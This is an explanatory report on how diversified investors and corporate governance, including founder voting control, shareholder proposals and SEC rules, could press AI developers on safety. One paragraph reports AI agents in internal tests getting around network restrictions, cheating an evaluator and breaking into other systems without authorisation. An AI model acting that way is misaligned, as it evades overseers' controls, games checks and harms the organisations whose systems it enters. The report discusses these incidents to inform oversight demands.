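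Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, but it does not slow anyone down. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, though the White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

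Gan points out that the Accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so each developer still has as much to gain from going faster. If the audits led developers to use 25% of their computing power for safety instead of 5%, racing developers in the model would raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%, all they had left. If the audits made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel about 26% to 34% of the benefit.

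The audits might still help by telling each developer how far the others have got, a benefit that Gan's model leaves out. By Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning, developers could then pace themselves more easily. The Accord doesn't require anyone to publish audit results, so investors could usefully ask for them.

Anthropic went further by delaying pretraining of its next frontier Claude model by six weeks, which Amodei (2026) announced on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The start moved from November to January, and the delay did not affect the models customers already use, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone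 dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

In Gan's main example, if all three developers reached the end of the takeoff six weeks later, H would fall by about 0.12 and the chance of catastrophe would drop from 75% to about 72%. If only one did so and the others carried on as before, the chance would drop to about 74%. A delay of two or three days would lower it by a fraction of a percentage point.

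In his second essay, Amodei also proposes five principles for legislation, listed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Three cover risk assessments, testing and audits, and outside evaluators with the same access as employees. The other two would directly limit the speed of AI development, partly to stop AI systems from taking over the work of building their successors. A law based on those two could bind American developers with no universal owners among their shareholders, and it wouldn't depend on managers caring about their shareholders' other investments.

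## Where diversified investors have votes in AI developers

Shared ownership can slow a race only if the people running each developer have some reason to listen to diversified owners. At most leading AI developers, a few insiders can outvote everyone else. Investors have much more voting power at Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. These companies also build AI models, but they matter to the race mainly because they sell chips and computing power to other developers.

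| Developer | Who has control | Their share of the equity | Their voting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven founders and a trust | Founders about 13%, trust none | Founders have at least 50.1% of the general vote; trust elects four of seven directors |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Elon Musk | About 42% | 85% just before its June 2026 listing |
| Alphabet, owner of Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Less than 11% | 52.7% |
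| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 13% | 61% |
| OpenAI (unlisted) | OpenAI Foundation | About 26% | Appoints the board |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia | No single shareholder | – | One vote per share |

Tallarita found that insiders with large stakes control much of the oil industry. AI founders can manage with smaller stakes because their companies have issued shares with unequal votes. The founders' shares at Alphabet and Meta carry ten votes each, while ordinary shares carry one. If ten-vote shares are a fraction b of the total, they have a majority when:

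10b > 1 − b, which means b > 9.1%

At Alphabet, 45% of the shares have no vote, which lowers the threshold to 5%. Zuckerberg owns roughly 13% of Meta but has 61% of its votes, according to *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal on the website of PRI, an investor network.

A founder who holds a majority of the votes can ignore every other shareholder's portfolio. In the extended version of Gan's race model, λ would then be close to zero at that company, no matter how much of it diversified investors owned.

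### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | Yes | One per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total |
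| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters only |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |

The general vote settles most shareholder questions, and the founders win it even if everyone else votes against them. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together, the founders' Class A shares make up roughly 13% of the company. The $6 billion of shares that Nasdaq-100 funds may buy in December would carry well under 1% of the general vote.

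Any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the Class F vote (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they can't reach a majority, the Class F share's votes follow the split among Class A holders, who would then decide the matter. This can't happen on a yes-or-no question while all seven founders take part, because one side must have at least four. The Class F share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

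Even then, ordinary shareholders would not control the board. The general vote elects only three of the seven directors, and the Trust elects the other four, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The trustees choose their own successors, and the Trust's power has no expiry date. The Trust now elects more directors than under the original design, which gave it one of five at first and three later, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance).

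The four current trustees are the head of a global health charity, a national security expert, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. A universal owner worried about Anthropic's conduct would therefore need to persuade four founders, or persuade the trustees and hope that the founders did not resist.

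### The other controlled developers

SpaceX bought Musk's AI company, xAI, early in 2026, so xAI became publicly traded when SpaceX listed, five months before Anthropic did. The Council of Institutional Investors objected to the terms of SpaceX's offering in *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), on behalf of American funds with about $5.2 trillion. Musk had 85.1% of the votes before the offering, and his class of shares elects 51% of the directors for as long as any share of that class exists.

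SpaceX's rules make it hard even to put a question to a vote. Under bylaws that SpaceX proposed before listing, a shareholder must hold 3% of the voting shares for six months and solicit holders of at least 67% of the voting power. Musk has enough of the voting power that nobody could reach 67% without soliciting him.

Large pension funds had tried to prevent this. The California fund CalPERS and two New York officials wrote to SpaceX before it published its terms, and Fortune (2026) found that the published document contained every provision they had criticised. Investors have the most bargaining power before a listing, when a company still wants their money. But index funds will buy the shares later whatever votes come with them, so a threat to stay away is not very credible.

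OpenAI may be the next test. It filed confidentially for a listing in June, according to *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (Wheatley, 2026). In November it was still raising private money, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).

According to Pritchard's *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026), the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds about 26% of OpenAI and Microsoft about 27%, but only the foundation appoints the board. The foundation could sell its whole stake and still control the board through a special share (Bracy, 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*). OpenAI calls this share Class N, the name Anthropic uses for stock with no vote. Investors might still weaken the foundation's control by offering less for OpenAI's shares because of it.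 A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI then asked state attorneys general to modify their October 2025 agreement with the company.

Diversified investors have even less say over Chinese developers, which make up only a small part of world share indices. Foreigners who buy shares in Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, own part of a Cayman Islands holding company. A partnership of senior managers has the right to nominate most of the holding company's directors. DeepSeek's founder controls the company, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund.

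### How many outside votes a proposal would need

Suppose insiders cast a fraction f of all votes and oppose a shareholder proposal. It passes only if the share of outside votes in favour is greater than:

0.5 ÷ (1 − f)

At Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, a proposal to give every share one vote received 1.31 billion votes for and 3.65 billion against, according to Meta's *Form 8-K Current Report* (2026). Zuckerberg had 3.42 billion votes, so other shareholders cast about 1.54 billion. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) allows the same calculation for Alphabet, assuming all holders of ten-vote shares voted with the board.

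| Company | Insider votes | Outside votes cast | Share of outside votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 3.42 billion | 1.54 billion | 161% |
| Alphabet | 8.36 billion | 4.01 billion | 154% |
| Microsoft, if insiders cast 1% | – | – | 50.5% |

Zuckerberg can defeat any proposal at Meta, even if every other shareholder votes for it, because they have only 39% of the votes between them. Page and Brin together can do the same at Alphabet.

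At Microsoft, a proposal needs barely more than half of the outside votes to pass. If BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street hold about a fifth of Microsoft, as they do of the average S&P 500 company, they could supply about 40% of the votes needed. At a company where a founder held 10% of the votes, the threshold would rise only to 55.6% of the outside votes, so diversified investors could still win.

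Winning such a vote doesn't force the company to act, because most American shareholder proposals are only requests. But directors at Microsoft, Amazon or Nvidia who ignored a majority would risk losing their seats at the next election, whereas at Meta only Zuckerberg has enough votes to remove directors.

### What a losing vote can still do

Votes on failed proposals can still show what the other shareholders want. The equal-voting proposal at Meta won 26.5% of all votes, but *Meta AGM Results* estimates that it won 85.2% of those not cast by Zuckerberg. At Alphabet, the same kind of adjustment raises support for a similar proposal from 31.1% to an estimated 95.9% and lowers support for executives' pay from 80.75% to 40.7%. Outsiders have to estimate these figures because neither company publishes results by share class. A proposal that Meta publish such results won an estimated 64.7% of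 the votes other than Zuckerberg's but still failed.

These figures could embarrass a board or give regulators evidence that a company's owners are unhappy. They could also matter to directors who care about their reputations or sit on other boards. John Hennessy, who chairs Alphabet's governance committee, won 85% of all votes but only an estimated 53.8% of those outside the founders' share class.

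Losing votes that changed what a developer did are harder to find. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* identifies only one shareholder proposal, out of ten, that might have influenced the company. That proposal asked Alphabet to add AI oversight to the charter of the board's audit committee. Alphabet opposed it, citing the risk and compliance committee it had created in October 2025. Alphabet may have created that committee because it expected the demand, but it may have wanted the committee anyway.

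Founder control also makes it harder to resubmit a proposal that fails. Under US rules, a proposal needs 5% support at its first vote to return the next year, and 15% at a later vote. Outsiders cast about a third of the votes at Alphabet, so a proposal the founders oppose needs about 15% of outside votes the first time and 46% later. The proposal on the audit committee won only 3.7% of the total vote, though its estimated 11.5% of outside votes would have qualified it to return at a company without a controlling shareholder.

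### Whether founders and trustees protect safety

Companies usually defend unequal votes as a way for founders to pursue a longer-term vision (Fortune, 2026). For AI, the argument is that shareholders may want faster releases than is safe. A campaign like Engine No. 1's at ExxonMobil could replace directors who had agreed to delay a dangerous model at a developer with equal votes, but it would fail at Anthropic.

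Anthropic makes a related argument for its Trust. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. But this legal form doesn't make directors answer to anyone who represents the public. The Trust is supposed to provide that accountability through trustees with no financial interest in the company.

The argument supports independent trustees better than it supports founders. A founder loses more from a costly safety measure than a diversified investor does, so founder control makes a developer safer only if the founder cares enough about safety to accept that loss. The same kind of voting control that lets Amodei and the other founders delay a model would also let Musk or Zuckerberg ignore investors who wanted a delay.

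Anthropic's own commitment to safety also has limits. Mowshowitz takes its filing to mean that it won't slow down unilaterally beyond measures such as using outside evaluators, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it doesn't use AI to build better AI. Its founders are freer than most executives to put safety first, but they still have to compete.

Outside shareholders might not demand much more caution even if they had control. At Alphabet in 2026, none of the four AI proposals would have won a majority even without the founders' class of shares, and the most popular reached an estimated 37.6%. The proposals asked only for reports and oversight, which cost a company far less than a delay.

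Investors may also tolerate founder control because it has earned them high returns. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies that listed with unequal votes since 1980 beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. The Council of Institutional Investors thinks unequal votes tend to damage value over longer periods and wants them to end within seven years of a listing. For SpaceX, that deadline would be 2033, which could be too late if the most dangerous AI arrives sooner.

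### Reaching developers through other companies

Diversified investors own much more of Anthropic than their direct holdings suggest. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that Amazon has 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, together worth about $308 billion at the offering price. A fund with 1% of Amazon and 1% of Alphabet therefore had an indirect interest of about $3.1 billion before Anthropic joined any index. Amazon could raise its stake to 23.6% by converting all the notes it holds.

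Neither stake carries a vote, and neither do the shares that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC bought for $26 billion alongside the public offering. The shares gain votes if their owners sell them to unaffiliated buyers, but those buyers would share 49.9% of the general vote with the other Class A holders.

These cross-holdings could make the race slightly less intense. If Google cared only about its own returns, it would value a dollar of Anthropic's profit at about 13 cents, so its λ towards Anthropic would be 0.13. But Anthropic's founders don't gain when Google profits unless they own Google shares.

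Suppliers may have more influence over AI developers through contracts than through shares. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. It also made about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A cloud company could make future computing power, or a place in its marketplace, conditional on an outside safety test. Shareholders could ask Amazon and Microsoft to do this, and no founder controls the vote at either company.

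A supplier's condition could also apply to several developers at once, including unlisted ones. Nvidia's chips and Microsoft's cloud serve many companies that index investors cannot influence through shareholdings. If every large supplier set the same condition, no developer could avoid it by switching suppliers, though an agreement among suppliers to do this would raise questions under competition law.

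Suppliers have a conflict of interest because they earn more when developers build more. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips, a condition that rewards expansion. AMD could have tied the money to safety tests instead. Amazon and Google also sell models that compete with Claude, so Anthropic would have reason to suspect that a safety demand from either was meant to hold it back. Zinner notes that having contractual rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

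The signed contracts would protect suppliers from some of the losses caused by a delay. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon the promised minimum even if it trains models more slowly, so in a short delay they would mainly lose future orders. Anthropic would bear most of the immediate cost, and it might respond by finding other uses for the computing power it had already paid for.

Universal owners also have votes at the banks, power companies and hospitals that buy AI. These customers risk direct losses if a model fails or helps an attacker, so they have their own reason to insist on testing before they install it. One bank has little influence over a developer with thousands of customers, but a universal owner could press many banks to adopt the same requirement. This would affect the models a developer sells more than those it keeps for its own research, which customers never see.

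## How investors can press AI developers, and what they have done so far

An investor who wants an AI developer to take more care can ask in private, ask in public, put the request to a vote, try to remove directors, or attach conditions to new money. The later steps put more pressure on the company, but fewer investors are willing to take them.

| Instrument | Who can start it | What it can compel | Cost to the investor |
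|---|---|---|---|
| Private meeting | Any shareholder the company agrees to see | Nothing | Staff time |
| Published expectations | Any investor | Nothing | Research, and staff to check who complies |
| Shareholder proposal | In the US, a holder of as little as $2,000 of shares for three years | A vote, usually on a request the board may refuse | Small, unless there is a campaign |
| Vote against a director | Any shareholder with votes | At most large US companies, an offer to resign | Almost nothing |
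| Contested board election | A shareholder who nominates rival candidates | New directors, if they win | Nearly $30 million at ExxonMobil |
| Terms on new money | A lender or a buyer of new shares | Whatever the company signs | The deal may go to someone else |

Milder forms of pressure work mainly because the investor might later use stronger ones, so they are weak at a company whose founder can outvote everyone else. Conditions on new funding can work even at such a company, if it needs the money.

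### Private meetings and the 5% rule

Several investors have met with companies about AI, according to Majority Action. In 2025 the California teachers' pension fund, CalSTRS, met executives of 18 companies to learn how AI was affecting jobs in labour-intensive industries such as retail and healthcare. The asset manager Federated Hermes focuses on companies that build applications on top of AI models. It thinks these companies shape how most people use AI, and smaller companies give it better access to their managers. But these companies can't decide how a developer trains the underlying model, or whether the developer keeps a dangerous model for its own use.

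US rules limit how hard the largest asset managers can press a company in meetings. An investor that owns more than 5% of a listed company must report its stake to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A passive investor can use a short form, Schedule 13G, but one that wants to influence control of the company must file Schedule 13D, which requires it to disclose its plans and keep the disclosure up to date.

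In February 2025, SEC staff said an investor could lose its passive status by pressing managers to make a specific change, for example by making its support for directors depend on that change. It could explain its views and how it votes without losing that status. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly stopped meeting companies while they worked out what the guidance meant.

BlackRock and Vanguard each own more than 5% of most large American companies. Under the guidance, either can tell Microsoft that it favours outside testing of AI models, but it may have to file the longer form if it threatens to vote against the chair unless Microsoft agrees. Norway's fund owns about 1.5% of the average company, so it can make that threat without having to file the form. But investors who agree to act together have to add up their stakes, and four funds with 1.5% each would be over the 5% limit.

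### What investors say they expect

Some investors publish what they want from every company, which saves them from repeating it in thousands of meetings. Majority Action's brief covers two asset managers, a pension fund and a coalition that have gone further than most:

| Investor | Main demands | Closest they come to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's fund | Board accountability, transparency and risk management | Human oversight and control of AI; outside audits |
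| L&G, a British asset manager | A named director or committee responsible for AI; yearly board training | Outside audits; extra controls on high-risk systems |
| Railpen, for British railway pensions | Accountability for harm to society and the environment | Treats AI as a risk to the whole system |
| Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI, mostly European managers | Ethical principles and proof that the company applies them | Human rights assessments for high-risk uses |

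Railpen's policy fits universal owner theory best, because it covers harm a company does to others. If a company's AI has an "egregious social impact" and its governance is poor, Railpen will consider voting against the director responsible. The harms listed in the policy are discrimination, misinformation, loss of privacy, emissions and job losses.

The San Francisco employees' pension fund takes a narrower view. It generally won't vote on the basis of AI oversight unless something has already gone wrong, and it may oppose directors if poor oversight has caused material harm to shareholders. A universal owner would need to vote before a catastrophe, when voting could still help. It would also need to consider harm to its other holdings, because an AI developer could damage every bank in the portfolio without hurting its own shareholders.

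San Francisco and Vermont are still ahead of larger American investors. As of February 2026, none of the 25 largest US asset managers or the 25 largest US public pension funds mentioned AI in their voting policies. Majority Action attributes this to political hostility to social and environmental investing, narrow readings of investors' legal duties and the lack of federal AI rules. It thinks European and British investors are ahead partly because they have broader legal duties and because the EU's AI Act made AI governance a matter of legal compliance.

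JPMorgan and Wells Fargo are replacing outside voting advisers with their own AI tools. Majority Action warns that such tools may handle system-wide risks badly if their makers train them mainly on company finances and past votes.

Shortly before Anthropic's listing, Caldecott (2026) wrote in *What do investors believe about AI?* that few investors had worked out their beliefs about AI and fewer still had written them down. He is helping to build a framework for judging how much AI society can absorb before the instability outweighs the benefits. A fund that had written down its answer could use it to decide what to ask of a company, how to vote and whether to invest.

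The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's roundtables tried to advance this, partly by asking the 62 investors what help they needed. The organisers also conducted 60 interviews. Most roundtable participants worked on stewardship of listed shares, so the resulting report mostly covers listed companies. When it appeared in April 2026, neither Anthropic nor xAI's owner, SpaceX, had listed, and OpenAI still hasn't. Stewardship teams could question Google or Microsoft but had little direct access to some of the most important developers.

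### The rule on shareholder proposals

A shareholder who can't persuade a company in private can submit a proposal for other shareholders to vote on. Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, an American company must include a qualifying proposal in the voting papers it sends to shareholders. The company can leave a proposal out on certain grounds, such as that it concerns ordinary business. For decades, companies that wanted to leave one out first asked SEC staff whether they objected.

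The rule has become much weaker since February 2025, when SEC staff said they would judge whether an issue was significant to the particular company rather than to society as a whole. This is a problem for a universal owner, who may be objecting to a risk that is small for the company but large for everyone else.

In November 2025, SEC staff stopped answering most requests from companies to exclude shareholder proposals, and on August 14, 2026 they stopped answering them altogether, according to Debevoise's *SEC Ends Rule 14a-8 No-Action Review Process* (2026). A company that wants to exclude a proposal must still give the SEC its reasons at least 80 days before it files its final voting papers, according to *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance). But the staff no longer judge those reasons, so a shareholder who disagrees may have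 to sue.

Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) found that Amazon tried to exclude twelve shareholder proposals from its ballot in 2025. SEC staff agreed with Amazon on five, shareholders withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot. Alphabet filed one exclusion notice that year and Meta filed none. Across all companies, shareholders submitted about 789 proposals in 2026, down from 951 the year before, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026).

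On September 16, the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind the rule, arguing that it exceeds the agency's legal authority and intrudes on state law. Comments closed on November 20, and McRitchie (2026) writes in *Lobby Day* that a final vote could come before the main 2027 season of annual meetings. If the rule is rescinded, shareholders' rights would depend on state law and on company bylaws, which boards can often change on their own.

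If a shareholder still raised a proposal at the meeting, managers could cast other shareholders' votes on it unless those shareholders had ticked a box to stop them. Some companies may keep the old system voluntarily. Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*).

The SEC estimates that ending the rule would save companies $39.6 million a year, or about $49,000 per proposal. McRitchie, who opposes the change, objects that the SEC put no dollar value on the rule's benefits. He cites research in which companies' shares rose by an extra 1.3% when a governance proposal passed. That is a good argument for proposals that make the company more valuable, but not for a universal owner's proposal that the company give up some profit.

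Such an owner would have to argue that proposals prevent losses elsewhere, though even a small reduction in risk would be enough. If all proposals together cut the yearly chance of a $500 billion cyberattack by 0.01 percentage points, the expected benefit would be $50 million, more than the SEC's total estimated saving, but nobody has shown that proposals reduce the risk by even that much.

The change would also undermine Jeffrey Gordon's idea that index funds should support proposals brought by others, because without Rule 14a-8 there would be fewer to support. The funds would have to make demands themselves, and the SEC's 2025 guidance makes that harder for the largest managers.

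### How AI proposals have fared

Early AI proposals did fairly well. About 21% of Microsoft's investors backed a request for a report on AI risks such as misinformation, and 37.5% of Apple's backed another AI proposal in February 2024, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Shareholders push for big tech to report on human rights risks*. Comcast and other companies agreed to disclose more about their use of AI when a labour group pressed them. That spring, misinformation proposals won 53.6% of independent shareholders' votes at Meta and 45.7% at Alphabet, according to Open MIC's *Generative artificial intelligence misinformation and disinformation*.

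Shareholders voted on 18 AI proposals in 2025. Majority Action found that eight won more than 20% of independent votes, and five of those won more than 30%. Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, including founders' votes, fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The number of AI proposals at the three companies exceeded ten for the first time in 2026.

These are some of the 2026 results. The counts for Alphabet come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, and most of the others come from Glass Lewis.

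| Company | Request | Votes for | Votes against | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Report on data centres and climate goals | – | – | 18.4% |
| Alphabet | Report on data used to train AI | 1.51bn | 10.81bn | 12.2% |
| Meta | Report on data used to train AI | – | – | 10.2% |
| Alphabet | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 1.15bn | 11.18bn | 9.3% |
| Alphabet | Report on data centres and climate goals | 0.91bn | 11.43bn | 7.3% |
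| Meta | Report on data centres and climate goals | – | – | 6.9% |
| Alphabet | Board committee to oversee AI | 0.46bn | 11.86bn | 3.7% |
| IBM | Report on AI bias | – | – | 2.4% |
| Alphabet | Report on water use and AI | 0.19bn | 12.13bn | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Advisory council of workers on AI | – | – | 0.001% |

Glass Lewis says support for new committees is weak because investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless the proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible remedy. Support has fallen for shareholder proposals in general, as well as for those on AI. Only about 7% of all proposals voted on in 2026 won a majority, well below earlier results.

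Almost none of this activity concerns catastrophe. Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026) describes eight AI proposals at four companies. Two were about training data, and the others were about misinformation, human rights, water, bias, chatbot privacy and jobs. None was about loss of control, and Glass Lewis mentions no such proposal in its review of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. The misinformation proposal at Alphabet used the phrase "existential threat", but the wording in Open MIC's *AI and Misinformation* shows that the phrase referred to a threat to generative AI technology.

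Proposals on misuse come closer to addressing catastrophic risk. On December 8, Microsoft's shareholders will vote on whether the company should report on how well it checks for human rights abuses by customers, such as armies, that use its AI and cloud services. A similar proposal won over 26% of the vote in 2025. The 2026 version has 56 sponsors, who together hold more than $300 million in Microsoft shares, nearly four times the value held by the earlier proposal's sponsors, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). At Alphabet, Norway's fund backed a proposal on customer data and government AI contracts, as reported in Fortune's *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (2026). It won 6% of the vote. Both proposals are about surveillance and war rather than engineered diseases or attacks on power grids.

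The gap is more likely due to who files proposals than to the cost of filing, since a few thousand dollars of shares is enough to file one. At Alphabet in 2026, religious, labour-linked and values-based investors filed six of the ten proposals, and conservative groups filed the rest. These groups mostly filed on causes they already cared about. Few of the pension funds that call themselves universal owners seem to have filed anything on AI.

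### Removing directors, and who would lead

Voting against a director costs almost nothing and threatens directors more personally than a shareholder proposal does. At most large American companies, a director who wins less than half of the votes must offer to resign, though the board can refuse. By May 21, 2026, Boardroom Alpha had counted 8,167 votes on directors that year, and the director had won less than half in only 18 of them. The main causes were directors holding too many other jobs, anger over executive pay, and fights over control of the company.

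Every Meta director won at least 82% of the vote in 2026, according to Barchart's *Meta Platforms investors reject proposals as Zuckerberg bets big on AI*. Mark Zuckerberg casts roughly two thirds of the votes, so a director could reach 82% even if most of the other votes were against them.

In a contested election, a shareholder nominates rival candidates and asks other owners to elect them. Boardroom Alpha counted four such contests at American companies by late May, and the challengers won two. Only this kind of vote can put people who want more safety on a board, but somebody has to organise and pay for it.

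In *The Coming Shift in Shareholder Activism*, the Columbia law professor John Coffee doubts that activist hedge funds would campaign to reduce systematic risk. Such a fund typically buys just over 5% of a company, demands changes, and makes money when the share price rises. A campaign to reduce systematic risk may lower the price instead. In Coffee's example, an oil company that cuts its emissions loses 25% of its value, while each of the companies that benefit gains less than 1%, so a hedge fund that owns the oil company and little else would lose money.

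Engine No. 1's victory at ExxonMobil is a partial exception. The hedge fund managed only $250 million and owned at most $50 million of ExxonMobil's shares, but it set aside nearly $30 million for its campaign. Two large Californian pension funds backed it from the start. Between the day before the vote and the end of that week, ExxonMobil's share price rose by 11 cents to $58.37, a gain of about $94,000 on a $50 million stake. Coffee thinks such a fund may still benefit if the publicity brings it new clients, but he expects few others to follow.

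Index investors could gain much more, but they prefer to follow, partly because leading a campaign invites political attacks. Consider again the safety measure that costs an AI developer $20 billion and spares other companies $50 billion. Suppose a $30 million campaign has a 10% chance of securing it, about the success rate that Gosling reports for one set of climate engagements. An owner with a fraction s of every company should pay for the whole campaign if:

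0.10 × s × ($50bn − $20bn) > $30 million, which means s > 1%

Norway's fund, with about 1.5%, would expect to gain $45 million. A pension fund with 0.1% would expect to gain only $3 million, so it would need to share the cost with at least ten others like it. A manager with 5% would expect to make $150 million for its clients, but at a fee of 0.1% a year, it would earn only an extra $150,000 for itself. The very largest asset owners, or a group of smaller ones, are therefore the natural leaders.

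Coffee proposes that diversified investors help pay for a challenge that someone else leads. If the target company has to reimburse the challenger's reasonable expenses, every shareholder pays in proportion to its stake and no fund subsidises its rivals. He also considers a "public interest" challenger, which would not need to profit from the shares. In AI, a safety organisation could do this at Microsoft, Amazon or Nvidia, where no founder controls the vote, but it would still need support from the big asset managers.

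### Conditions on new money

A developer that needs money may agree to terms that its shareholders could never impose by vote. A lender could require outside testing of each new model and charge a higher interest rate if the developer fails to arrange it. On a $10 billion loan, an extra 0.25 percentage points of interest would cost the developer $25 million a year. That might persuade it to accept testing, but not to accept a delay that would cost it billions.

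To win a safety condition, an investor has to ask for it before paying, and other investors must be unwilling to pay without it. Anthropic's listing was a poor opportunity for this. SOC Investment Group, a labour-linked shareholder group, urged caution beforehand. The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety published a statement, which now has more than 1,000 signatories, on the risks Anthropic was taking. The sale still set a record, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*.

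Private funding rounds are more promising because fewer investors take part and each negotiates directly. A pension fund in OpenAI's next round could ask for regular safety reports or a right to be told about serious incidents. But a small investor has little bargaining power, and a large group that insisted on the same terms might be challenged under competition law.

### What a safety demand could contain

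Owners who need demands they can verify could start with three questions from Rosenbacke and colleagues, who propose that builders, funders, regulators and users of advanced AI should all answer them in public: who inside the organisation can say no, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check.

An acceptable answer has to contain a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a power to stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. If nobody has tested it, the company should admit this. A shareholder could turn these ideas into four requests:

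| Request | What the company would publish |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Who tests each model, what they can see, who pays them and what happens if they object |
| Incident reports | How many serious incidents occurred, and when staff noticed and understood each one |
| A person able to stop a release | The person's name, when the power took effect and when they last used or tested it |
| Speed of checking | How long the company took to build each model and how long it took to check it |

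The request for two dates in incident reports comes from events at OpenAI in 2026. Between May and July, AI agents in its internal tests got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and broke into parts of OpenAI's and another company's systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. An investor who saw only a count of known incidents in June would not have learned of the problem. Anthropic later searched about 141,000 of its test records and found four cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Investors could ask every developer to run a similar search.

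The power to stop a release also needs protection inside the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each important decision to be challenged, before the company acts on it, by someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on it going ahead. The challenge should also cover earlier choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. They think the most useful measure is how many decisions changed after a challenge. A count of stopped releases could mislead, because good challenges may solve problems before a release needs to be stopped.

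Publishing all this would place some burden on a developer, but it wouldn't have to slow down or reveal how its models work. The answers would also give investors the information they need to judge more burdensome demands. Rosenbacke and colleagues see publication as only a first step, to be followed by contracts that let an outsider stop a release, and then by law. Lenders and buyers of new shares could write these contracts.

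Some developers have already promised part of this. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving outside evaluators permanent access like employees have. Microsoft has published draft rules under which its models must never resist correction or shutdown, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that such rules don't settle who decides to shut a model down.

Microsoft would be a good company for a universal owner to press on AI safety. It has no controlling shareholder, it has promised to keep accepting shareholder proposals through 2027, and a proposal about misuse of its technology has already won more than a quarter of shareholders' votes. A proposal asking Microsoft to name the person who can stop a dangerous model would give BlackRock, Vanguard and the large pension funds a direct vote on loss of control over AI.

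## Whether universal owners have acted on other market-wide risks

BlackRock, Vanguard and the large pension funds have little record on loss of control over AI, but they have voted on climate change for well over a decade. Climate change is also a good test of universal owner theory because the harm reaches the whole economy, many of the votes are public, and outsiders can measure a company's emissions. If the theory is right, the most diversified investors should have pressed polluters harder than other investors did.

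### How the most diversified managers voted

Brière, Pouget and Ureche-Rangau (2019), in *Do universal owners vote to curb negative corporate externalities?*, tested this prediction on 213 American fund families (a family is all the funds run by one asset manager). The study covers their votes on 13,108 shareholder resolutions at 2,352 companies from 2013 to 2016. The research centre of the French asset manager Amundi published it.

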